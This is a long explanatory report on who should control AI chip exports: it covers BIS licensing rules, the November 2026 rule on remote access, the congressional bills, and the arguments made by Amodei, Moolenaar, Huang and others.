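# Who should decide where AI chips are sold: governments or companies

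## What AI chips are and how their export is controlled

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A few American firms design most of the strongest ones. Since October 2022 the US government has required sellers to get a licence before sending them to China, and it has expanded and shortened the list of other destinations that need one several times. People disagree about whether the president's officials, Congress, the companies that make the chips, or a group of allied governments acting together should decide where the chips can be sold. In early December 2026 Congress was close to adding its own chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

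### The chip, and why one is never enough

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are designed to multiply and add numbers quickly. An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers called parameters. To use the model, a computer multiplies the input by these parameters and adds up the products, repeating the process through a series of layers. A laptop processor has perhaps ten cores that can each do almost any task, while an accelerator has thousands of small, less versatile circuits that multiply and add in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do up to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The later H200 has the same peak rate and more memory.

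Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the computer measures the error, and every parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One H100 running at full speed would need some 1,200 years to do this, and Meta used more than 16,000 of them at once.

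Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training it, but still far more than one. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model requires at least eleven of them. A service with millions of users runs many copies of the model.

The chips in a cluster constantly pass partial results to one another, so builders pack them eight to a server, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with very fast links. A thousand chips on one network can train a model that a thousand scattered chips cannot. Regulators now consider compute, the amount of computing power available to train or run models, as well as individual chips.

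### Who supplies what

Nvidia, based in California, sells most of the world's AI accelerators, and AMD, its American rival, sells a smaller share. Google and Amazon design their own, largely for their own cloud services. All four outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, whose factories (called foundries or fabs) make chips to other companies' designs. Specialist firms then package and test many of the chips.

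High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in the same package. It consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor's circuits in use. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

The factories depend on a few toolmakers. ASML of the Netherlands builds the scanners that print tiny patterns onto silicon wafers, and is the only company that makes the type needed for the most advanced chips. Tokyo Electron of Japan and several American firms make machines for other steps. China has its own chip designers, most notably Huawei, but its factories lack ASML's best scanners.

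An outside government can therefore restrict a country's supply of AI chips by controlling exports of the finished chips, their memory, or the tools used to make them. The United States has done all three. In December 2024, for example, it placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the rules as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

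Firms differ in how much revenue they expect from China. Eastland reports for Bloomberg that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. Nvidia has told investors to expect nothing from China, although it took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### How a licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods and forbid their export without permission. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations, issues the licences and pursues violators. The Act also lets BIS change its rules without the advance notice and public comment that most federal agencies must allow. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), issued without them in January 2026, relaxed the terms for selling the H200 chip to China. Congress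 has no vote on such changes, and much of the current debate is about whether it should.

A seller first classifies the product on the control list. Accelerators fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, doubled because each step is two operations, then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For the H100, that is about 495 × 2 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set for the main entry in 2023.

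The seller then looks at the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains close allies, while groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. The chip rules also treat Macau as if it were in D:5.

Some export controls apply to particular buyers, wherever they are. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 BIS added seven Southeast Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. A listed company can get around the restriction by buying through a subsidiary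 that is not listed. In 2025 BIS wrote a rule to cover affiliates, then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is extended (BIS, 2025).

Since November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence to supply AI chips to any firm whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule therefore covers the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. In May 2026 some exporters were unsure whether the rule still applied, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

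Finally, end-use rules require a licence when the seller has "knowledge" that the goods will be used for a forbidden purpose, even if they could otherwise be exported to that country without one. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so a seller who ignores warning signs cannot plead ignorance.

If a licence is required and no standing exception applies, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on the review standard BIS has announced beforehand. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. There is also a presumption of approval. The standard also affects whether sellers apply. When BIS moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review,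 it estimated that the change alone would bring 100 more applications a year.

### How US law reaches goods made abroad

An H100 may never enter the United States. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, the memory comes from South Korea, another plant in Asia builds the server, and the buyer may be in Singapore. US export rules still apply through several legal routes.

American goods stay under US jurisdiction after they leave the country. A sale from Singapore to Indonesia is a "reexport" and a transfer between two firms inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer", and each can need a US licence as the original shipment did. Under the *de minimis* rule, foreign products with American parts are also covered once the controlled American share passes a minimum, generally a quarter of the product's value.

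The foreign direct product rule extends US control to items made entirely abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American design software and American machines, so the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip, whoever designed it. A controlled chip remains controlled when someone builds it into a foreign server.

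The reach of American export controls is limited by the need for foreign governments and companies to cooperate. TSMC complies because it depends on American tools and customers. ASML's machines are mostly Dutch, so Washington has had to negotiate with The Hague to get much of what it wanted there.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The present rules date mostly from 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. An interim final rule is binding immediately, but the agency collects comments on it, in this case until 19 January 2027, and may revise it. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but which BIS never enforced. The table below follows the summaries in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and in National Law Review (2026).

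| Sale of controlled AI chips | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under 21,000 TPP (the H200, for instance) to buyers in China or Macau | Yes | Case by case, if the seller meets set conditions |
| Anything else to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and the United Arab Emirates | Yes, with some exceptions | Presumption of approval |
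| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer has US headquarters | Case by case |
| A data centre in any foreign country that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP to firms from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Case by case |
| Buyers in Germany, Japan and most other allied countries, with no such link | No | |

The 21,000 limit falls between Nvidia's H200, at 15,832, and the B200 from its later Blackwell generation, at about 36,000.

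### The November 2026 rule

Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips still had three ways to get the use of them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lays out. It could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. It could have chips diverted through a third country. Or it could design its own and have a foundry outside China make them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with all three. (The document speaks throughout of "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage.)

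Renting, or remote access, was the widest gap in the controls. A customer in Shanghai can send data and code to a data centre in, say, Malaysia and get the results back without any chip crossing a border. The new rule applies first to whoever sells the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre it is supplying gives, or will give, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Capacity in separate buildings counts together if the operator runs them as one pool, so splitting a cluster between sites does not avoid the threshold.

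The seller must also count indirect access by a Chinese company, such as when a Singaporean start-up rents the chips to train a model for it. To show that it did not know of such access, the seller has to obtain the data centre's records of customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre will not or cannot supply them, that raises a red flag, and BIS presumes that the seller knew until the seller resolves it.

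A data-centre operator that bought its chips lawfully must get a licence once it begins renting to Chinese firms above the threshold, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already doing so before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to rank products and posts, provided someone files a report. Systems that generate text, images or code do not qualify. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since their chips have never left the country, so under its text a Chinese firm may still rent from an American facility.

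To prevent diversion, BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. After the controls on China tightened, the four Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Officials judge each application partly on the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can extend the requirement to other countries.

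Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped, to whom and in what quantity. An American cloud company can thus install chips in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not extend to the data-centre control, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the same American company needs a licence if its Malaysian data centre rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers.

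The third part concerns foundries. BIS already presumed that certain advanced logic chips were controlled data-centre chips unless the factory could show otherwise. It has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from a country of concern or one of the five newly listed countries, and it requires a licence when the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". The changes also affect friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

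### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 or H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit of 12,000,000. They would need 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw about one megawatt of power, whereas BIS guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to exceed the limit, because it is set in computing power and does not rise as chips improve. An operator would exceed it with 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of the later B300s. Five racks of the B200 generation, at 72 chips to a rack, are enough.

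Whether 758 H100s is a lot depends on the job. Running at their peak rate, they would take more than a year and a half to repeat the training of Meta's 2024 model. In practice they would take several years, because real clusters run well below peak. A company trying to train a leading model would pass the threshold many times over. The same chips go much further when running models, and their memory could hold 68 copies of Meta's. BIS says it wants to cover both training and running models, and the low figure suits the second aim better. WilmerHale's lawyers call the threshold "notably low" and expect more companies to trigger it than would have triggered the Diffusion Rule, which let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a licence.

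### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services but has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new statute, and questions whether the 2018 Act supports every part of the rule. The doubt is strongest for operators that bought chips years ago and now only rent them out, whereas requiring a licence to sell a chip for a known use is established practice.

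BIS also claims that part of the restriction dates from its 2023 rule, which covered exports "for an entity" based in China. In the November document, BIS states that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese firm remotely used more than half their computing power. It says companies that read the rule otherwise "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these assertions about past deployments as significant but contestable. Operators who relied on the earlier advice have an evident grievance, and a court may have to settle the dispute.

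### Congress and the four positions

Congress is considering stronger restrictions as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to include three measures: the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China; the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips; and the Match Act, which would press allies to tighten limits on chipmaking tools. Negotiators had not yet released the merged text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Eastland reports that the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.

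Those who favour denial want a law that keeps the best chips from China and other rivals, so that no president can bargain the restriction away. Others would leave sales to the companies and, like the American chip makers' trade association SIA (2025), object to worldwide licences and country quotas. A third camp wants the government to let American chips spread abroad, including to rivals, on conditions that it sets and can change through the licence. A fourth wants the United States and its allies to agree among themselves who may buy, how much, and with what safeguards.

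## The case for denying rivals the best chips

The best-known case for keeping advanced chips from China comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In Congress, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, want to write restrictions into law. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), has proposed a formula for setting them. These people disagree about how much to forbid, but they argue in much the same way:

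1. Compute drives AI capability. Whoever has more chips can train better models and run more copies of them.
2. The rival cannot make enough good chips itself, so its compute depends heavily on what it can buy.
3. AI capability turns into military, cyber and surveillance power.
4. The next few years matter most, so delaying a rival now is worth more than delaying it later.
5. A company that sells chips does not pay for the harm its sales do to national security, so the state has to decide whether they go ahead.

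If all five premises hold, the state should refuse any sale that would add much to the rival's compute.

### Compute and capability

AI developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws. Amodei illustrates this with round numbers in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent.

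Amodei was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model had just come close to the leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. Many people concluded that chips mattered less than Washington thought. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was roughly on the existing trend, in which he guessed that the cost of reaching any given level of quality was falling about fourfold a year. When costs fall, developers still spend as much as before, or more, to build a smarter model, so whoever has the most chips stays ahead.

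His figures allow a rough estimate of how long a chip shortage would delay a rival. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American lab's compute but learns every efficiency trick at the same time. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the compute needed to match a given American model falls tenfold in about 20 months, so the Chinese lab matches it about 20 months late. If the Chinese lab's chip supply also grows threefold a year, the delay shrinks to about 11 months. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a similar lead, of 12 to 24 months.

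Anthropic describes the American advantage in compute as large but the present lead as only "at least several months". It attributes the difference to smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation complicates the case for denial because a chip ban does not directly prevent it. Anthropic argues that a lab short of compute would distil less effectively, and it wants separate measures against distillation.

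### How many chips China can make

In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while American companies were deploying around 14 million (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from July 2025, cites other estimates of Huawei's output, some of which reach 700,000 or more once they include chips that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms. According to the note, Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million of its Blackwell chips that year. Even the highest estimate of Chinese output is therefore small beside American supply. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in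 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Imports could therefore matter far more than domestic production. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objected to letting three Chinese firms receive more than 1.3 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. That was over six times the number of chips Huawei was projected to make that year, although each H20 does far fewer operations a second than Huawei's best chip. Tang and Tran (2026) similarly say in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling the stronger H200 helps Chinese firms make up their shortage of compute in the short term.

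Amodei expects some chips to get past a ban. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some of them probably smuggled, and he thinks $1 billion in trade can be hidden. But he expects the strongest AI to need millions of chips, and $100 billion in trade is much harder to hide.

### Military, cyber and surveillance power

In a July 2025 letter reported by Sanders and Keidan for Reuters, Moolenaar wrote that China must not use American chips to train models that would "power its military, censor its people, and undercut American innovation". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about huge swarms of autonomous drones, propaganda tailored to each person, AI that advises a government on strategy, and surveillance that could read all of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Today an autocrat needs people to carry out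 his orders, and some refuse, but AI could remove that limit.

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who thinks the controls have grown too broad, finds no evidence that any military is using an advanced generative model that would be decisive in a war. Anthropic answers that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases do not show that the models win battles, so Triolo's point stands for now.

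The evidence on hacking is stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it says can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the model first could have exploited such bugs. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the Firefox result comes from actual use.

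### Why the next few years

Amodei sees a need to hurry because AI already helps to build better AI, so a small lead might grow into a lasting one, and because this could happen while China cannot make enough chips. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, that China would probably catch up on chips within 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and called 10 to 15 years "an eternity".

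The case for denial probably depends most on the premise that AI will have a decisive moment soon. Critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry. If the decisive moment comes in 2028, a Chinese industry that matures in 2035 will be too late to matter, and the United States loses little by denying China chips. If AI instead improves steadily for decades with no decisive moment, the United States may give up sales, and influence over its rival's supply, for a delay that China eventually makes up. Nobody can know in advance which will happen. Amodei's original dates were 2026 and 2027, and Anthropic's 2026 paper focuses on 2028, so the expected moment has already moved back somewhat.

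### The harm a seller does not pay for

Economists call a cost that a transaction imposes on people who have no part in it an externality. If Nvidia earns a profit of $20,000 on a chip, but the sale raises the expected cost of defending the United States and its allies by $25,000, the company gains and the country as a whole is $5,000 worse off. Banks and Warren used the same reasoning in a March 2026 letter to Lutnick, telling him that BIS could not base licences on assurances from executives with "a financial stake in the outcome" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick*, 2026).

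The argument shows that sellers are badly placed to weigh the harm, but not that the harm exceeds the gain, and nobody has a reliable figure for the harm. Anthropic also has a stake, because it competes with Chinese AI companies and benefits when they have fewer chips, although Amodei denies that controls are a way to avoid competition. Officials can also trade access to chips for other things. Rhodium Group reports that Lutnick suggested the government reversed its H20 ban in July 2025 partly in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets. A statute would rule out such a bargain, and Banks told a forum in March 2026 that Congress must pass tighter controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

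The usual economic remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm. In the example, a tax of $25,000 a chip would stop this sale but allow any that earned the seller more than that. The H200 deal President Trump announced, which would give the government 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the Chinese sales, resembles such a tax. According to a congressional letter on Rep. Amo's website, the payment is probably illegal under the 2018 export control law. The payment is also poorly designed as a remedy for harm, because it depends on the chip's price and not on what the buyer will do with the chip.

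Even a well-designed tax would have trouble here. A tax on pollution works because the factories that choose to pay it are usually those whose output is worth the most. With AI chips, the buyer willing to pay the most may have state money and a military purpose. In his August letter, Moolenaar warns that China pays "far above market value for strategic technologies".

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, when a regulator is unsure of the costs, a cap on quantity does better than a tax if the harm from each extra unit climbs steeply, and a tax does better if it stays about level. By Amodei's account the harm from chip sales climbs steeply, since tens of thousands of chips change little but millions could change the balance of power. That favours a cap. A ban, which is a cap of zero, makes sense if even the first chips do more harm than good, or if officials cannot count chips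 well enough to enforce a higher limit. Chips also last for years, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that a buyer with enough of them "can make model after model".

### How much to deny

Amodei wants the widest ban. In the 2026 essay he writes that "we should absolutely not be selling chips, chip-making tools, or datacenters" to the CCP, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is strained, because hospitals and shops use AI chips too, and he says elsewhere that everyone should share in AI's benefits. He told ChinaTalk, however, that there was no reason to stop sales of gaming consoles.

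A narrower option is to ban only the newest generation of chips. The version of the AI Overwatch Act described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) would do this for two years. This denies the rival the chips it can least replace, but about 2.3 H200s match the peak speed of one Blackwell B200. A rival that can buy H200s freely can therefore do the same work with more chips, electricity and networking. The ban raises the rival's costs, but it caps the rival's compute only if something also limits the quantity of older chips.

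Banks and Warren first proposed a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would give American buyers 15 days to claim chips before a company could sell them abroad, MeriTalk reports. Warren said American customers should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Her argument is about scarcity at home, and it would hold even if Chinese AI posed no threat. By February 2026 Warren was planning to rework GAIN AI with Banks into a new bill that would also serve as the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act.

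The remaining proposal is a sliding scale, a threshold that rises over time. Before 2022 the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, changed the aim to as large a lead as possible, and the controls of October 2022 followed. Moolenaar would bring back a moving limit but tie it to what China can make instead of to the American frontier. BIS would let companies sell chips no more than slightly better than the best that China produces in commercial quantities. It would also hold China's total compute, domestic and imported, to 10 per cent of the American total. In April 2026 he introduced a bill with a limit of this kind. It would allow exports up to 110 per cent of the performance of Chinese chips made at scale, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act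 to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*.

The result depends on which measure of performance BIS uses. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a total processing performance of roughly 12,000, so a limit of 110 per cent of that would be about 13,000, which would exclude the H200. The H20, at about 2,400, would pass easily. But its memory bandwidth is about a quarter higher than the 910C's, so it would fail a limit based on bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running models. If BIS decided that Huawei could not make the 910C at scale without foreign help, every limit would be lower.

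Like the chip companies, Moolenaar wants Chinese firms to keep relying on American hardware, but he also wants to prevent the Chinese military from "leapfrogging ahead" with it, as he said in a speech covered by Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). Rhodium Group points out, however, that a rising threshold rewards China twice for progress on chips, because China gets a better chip of its own and Washington then lets it buy a better American one. The 10 per cent limit on total compute would reduce that reward if officials could measure Chinese production accurately.

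### What a lead is for

A lead in AI is valuable only if the leader uses the extra time. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making sure its own systems were safe, whereas neither country would dare to slow down if they were level. He admitted that the plan might prove futile. Six months of safety work could use up a lead of only several months. Export controls also do not require any American company to slow down, and American companies are racing one another as well as China. Amodei's reply is that one law could bind all of them, whereas no authority governs both the United States and China. His plan therefore needs a domestic safety law as well as a chip ban.

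A lead in AI would also have military and diplomatic uses. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough to defend themselves and to "contain" autocracies, and Anthropic adds that a large lead would let democracies write the rules for AI and negotiate with Beijing from strength. These advantages depend on the leader's own growth as well as its rival's shortage of chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that works on defence policy, warns that limits on permits and power supply could keep the United States from meeting its data centres' energy demand.

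These aims also conflict. Time spent on safety can't be spent extending a military lead. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the goal was only to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still benefit from AI in science and medicine. Containing the Chinese government is a larger aim, and the more openly American leaders pursue it, the more reason Beijing has to build its own chips, however expensive that is.

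## The case for leaving sales to companies

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known opponent of broad chip bans. Like Amodei, he wants the United States to have the best chips and to have them first. But he thinks American firms should be free to compete for foreign customers, including Chinese ones, and that stopping them hurts the United States. Some policy researchers in Washington agree with much of this.

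Supporters of leaving sales to companies argue that companies know more than officials about who wants chips and how many the factories can make. They also say that developers tend to stay with the chips they write software for, so each sale makes the next one easier. Foreign revenue, they add, pays for research, and a market that a company gives up is hard to win back.

### What companies know

Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview for his podcast, asked how Nvidia decides who gets chips when there are too few. Huang said the company forecasts demand with its customers and fills orders roughly first come, first served, but moves on to another customer if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. It does not auction chips to the highest bidder. Nvidia also commits money to suppliers long before it needs the parts, almost $100 billion by Patel's figure. Licensing officials see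 little of the information behind these decisions.

Trade lawyer Thomas Howell disputes some analysts' fear that making H200s for China would use up capacity Nvidia needed for American customers. In *Export Controls*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he writes that the H200 and the newer Vera Rubin use different TSMC processes, packaging and memory, so Nvidia has no practical way to shift production from one to the other. If he is right, Warren's complaint about Americans waiting in line behind Chinese firms does not apply to this chip. But the two supply chains are not fully separate, because both depend on the same few memory makers, and Howell himself writes that Nvidia is giving priority to capacity for its newer chips.

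Howell also argues more broadly that government should not direct private companies' commercial decisions at all. Federal agencies regulated prices and operations in transport and telecommunications until the 1970s, then largely stopped because markets did better. This is a good reason to let Nvidia decide how many of each chip to make. It is a weaker reason to let Nvidia judge whether a particular sale is dangerous, because the harm from a dangerous sale, unlike the harm from a badly set freight rate, falls mostly on people outside the deal. A buyer who plans to pass chips on to China will also hide this from the seller.

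### Why developers stay

Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools and ready-made code that the company has built up over about 20 years. When the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic are tuned for one company's chip, they usually run badly on another's or don't run at all. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang says that as more chips come into use, more developers write software for them, which makes the chips more useful and increases Nvidia's sales. He says half the world's AI developers are in China, so an American withdrawal would let a Chinese company start the same cycle.

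Even a temporary ban could have lasting effects. As a made-up example, suppose a Chinese lab spends $100 million a year on Nvidia chips. The same work on Huawei chips would cost $130 million a year, plus a one-time $40 million to rewrite the lab's software, so the lab will not switch by choice. If a ban forces it to, it pays the $40 million and starts tuning everything for Huawei. When Nvidia is allowed back, returning would cost another $40 million and save $30 million a year, so it would pay for itself in 16 months. But if Huawei has improved in the meantime and now costs only $10 million a year more, returning would take four years to pay off, and the lab may well stay with Huawei.

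But rewriting software doesn't cost a large buyer much more than a small one. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on chips, $40 million is a minor expense, and the company will mostly choose whichever chips are better value. Patel pointed out to Huang that five big cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue and can write their own kernels, and that two of the three leading models, Claude and Gemini, were arguably trained on Google's chips. Huang replied that most of the Nvidia chips in those clouds serve outside customers, who want hardware they can find anywhere. He said Nvidia's engineers can often double the speed of a lab's software, and he called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend".

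Software therefore seems to lock in thousands of smaller developers fairly firmly, but it has a much weaker hold on the few companies that train the strongest models. Those who favor denying chips to China worry mainly about the Chinese equivalents of those few companies.

### Revenue and lost markets

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a May 2025 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues that the American market alone is too small to support a globally competitive chip company. Designing a new chip costs a great deal before the company sells any. A firm that sells more chips spreads this cost further and has more money left for the next design. Chinese chip makers gain in the same way from the customers that Nvidia has to refuse. Huang told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about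 $50 billion a year, as much as the whole of Boeing.

The revenue argument works best when Nvidia has chips to spare. If Nvidia can sell every chip to someone else at the same price, it loses no revenue by refusing a Chinese order. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had a shortage, so the argument depends on Howell being right that making H200s for China does not take capacity from other chips.

Huang told Patel that policies like export controls had driven the American telecoms industry out of most of the world, until the country no longer controlled its own telecommunications. He did not say which policies he meant. Lucent, once the leading American maker of network equipment, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, after a crash in telecoms spending had badly damaged its business. Export controls were not the main reason for its decline. The example still shows that a country can lose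 an equipment industry and be without it 20 years later. Huang accepts that Nvidia might be beaten in China, but objects to leaving without competing: "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?"

### The argument over cyber-capable models

Patel said he was undecided about chip sales and would play devil's advocate. He asked whether it would threaten the United States if Chinese labs had the chips to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, and run millions of copies. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, of a kind abundant in China. China also has plenty of electricity and, he said, half the world's AI researchers. He thought the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and try to agree on what not to use AI for.

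Patel replied that, on some estimates, China can produce only a tenth as much compute as the United States, because its factories lack the best scanners. That might eventually be enough to train a model like Mythos, but an American lab trained one first and gave companies time to repair their software before releasing it. More compute also makes it possible to run more automated hackers after training, and a million are more dangerous than a thousand.

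Huang said this argument would work only if China had no compute, and that China had already passed any threshold Patel was worried about. He said China could connect four or ten times as many of its older chips because it has empty data centres that already have power. Those chips, he said, roughly match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and which developers used to train most of today's models.

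But Patel's argument holds without a threshold, because any extra compute is useful to a lab. The empty data centres support his case, since a country with spare power and too few chips can use every chip it imports. Huang's own figures also weaken his case. He said Blackwell is about 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper. If so, a country limited to Hopper-class chips could need up to 50 times the electricity for the same work, which would strain even a large surplus. He also said the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. That would leave China far below the tenth that Patel assumed, and make imported chips more valuable to it.

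Patel then asked what good it would do if Chinese labs reached Mythos-level capability first, but on Nvidia hardware. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." When Patel said the next few years were critical, Huang answered that this was all the more reason to have the world's models built on American technology during that time. His answer was about market position and did not address the danger of hacking. Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, which the United States does not send abroad however much it has. Huang called the analogy lousy, saying that China can make its own chips and that the same reasoning would apply to memory chips and electricity.

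Near the end, Patel asked Huang only to acknowledge that selling compute to China had a potential downside. Huang responded with the downside of giving up the world's second-largest technology market. He did not say how he would weigh the two downsides against each other.

### Models that run best on Huawei

Huang was more worried that DeepSeek would release a model on Huawei's chips first, which he told Patel would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He reasons that Chinese developers contribute more open models, which anyone can download and run, than developers in any other country. At present they build them on Nvidia's technology. If they tuned them for Huawei's chips instead, a company in Africa or Southeast Asia that wanted a good free model would buy Huawei chips because the model ran best on them. A ban on sales to China would then make Nvidia lose customers in countries where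 the ban does not apply.

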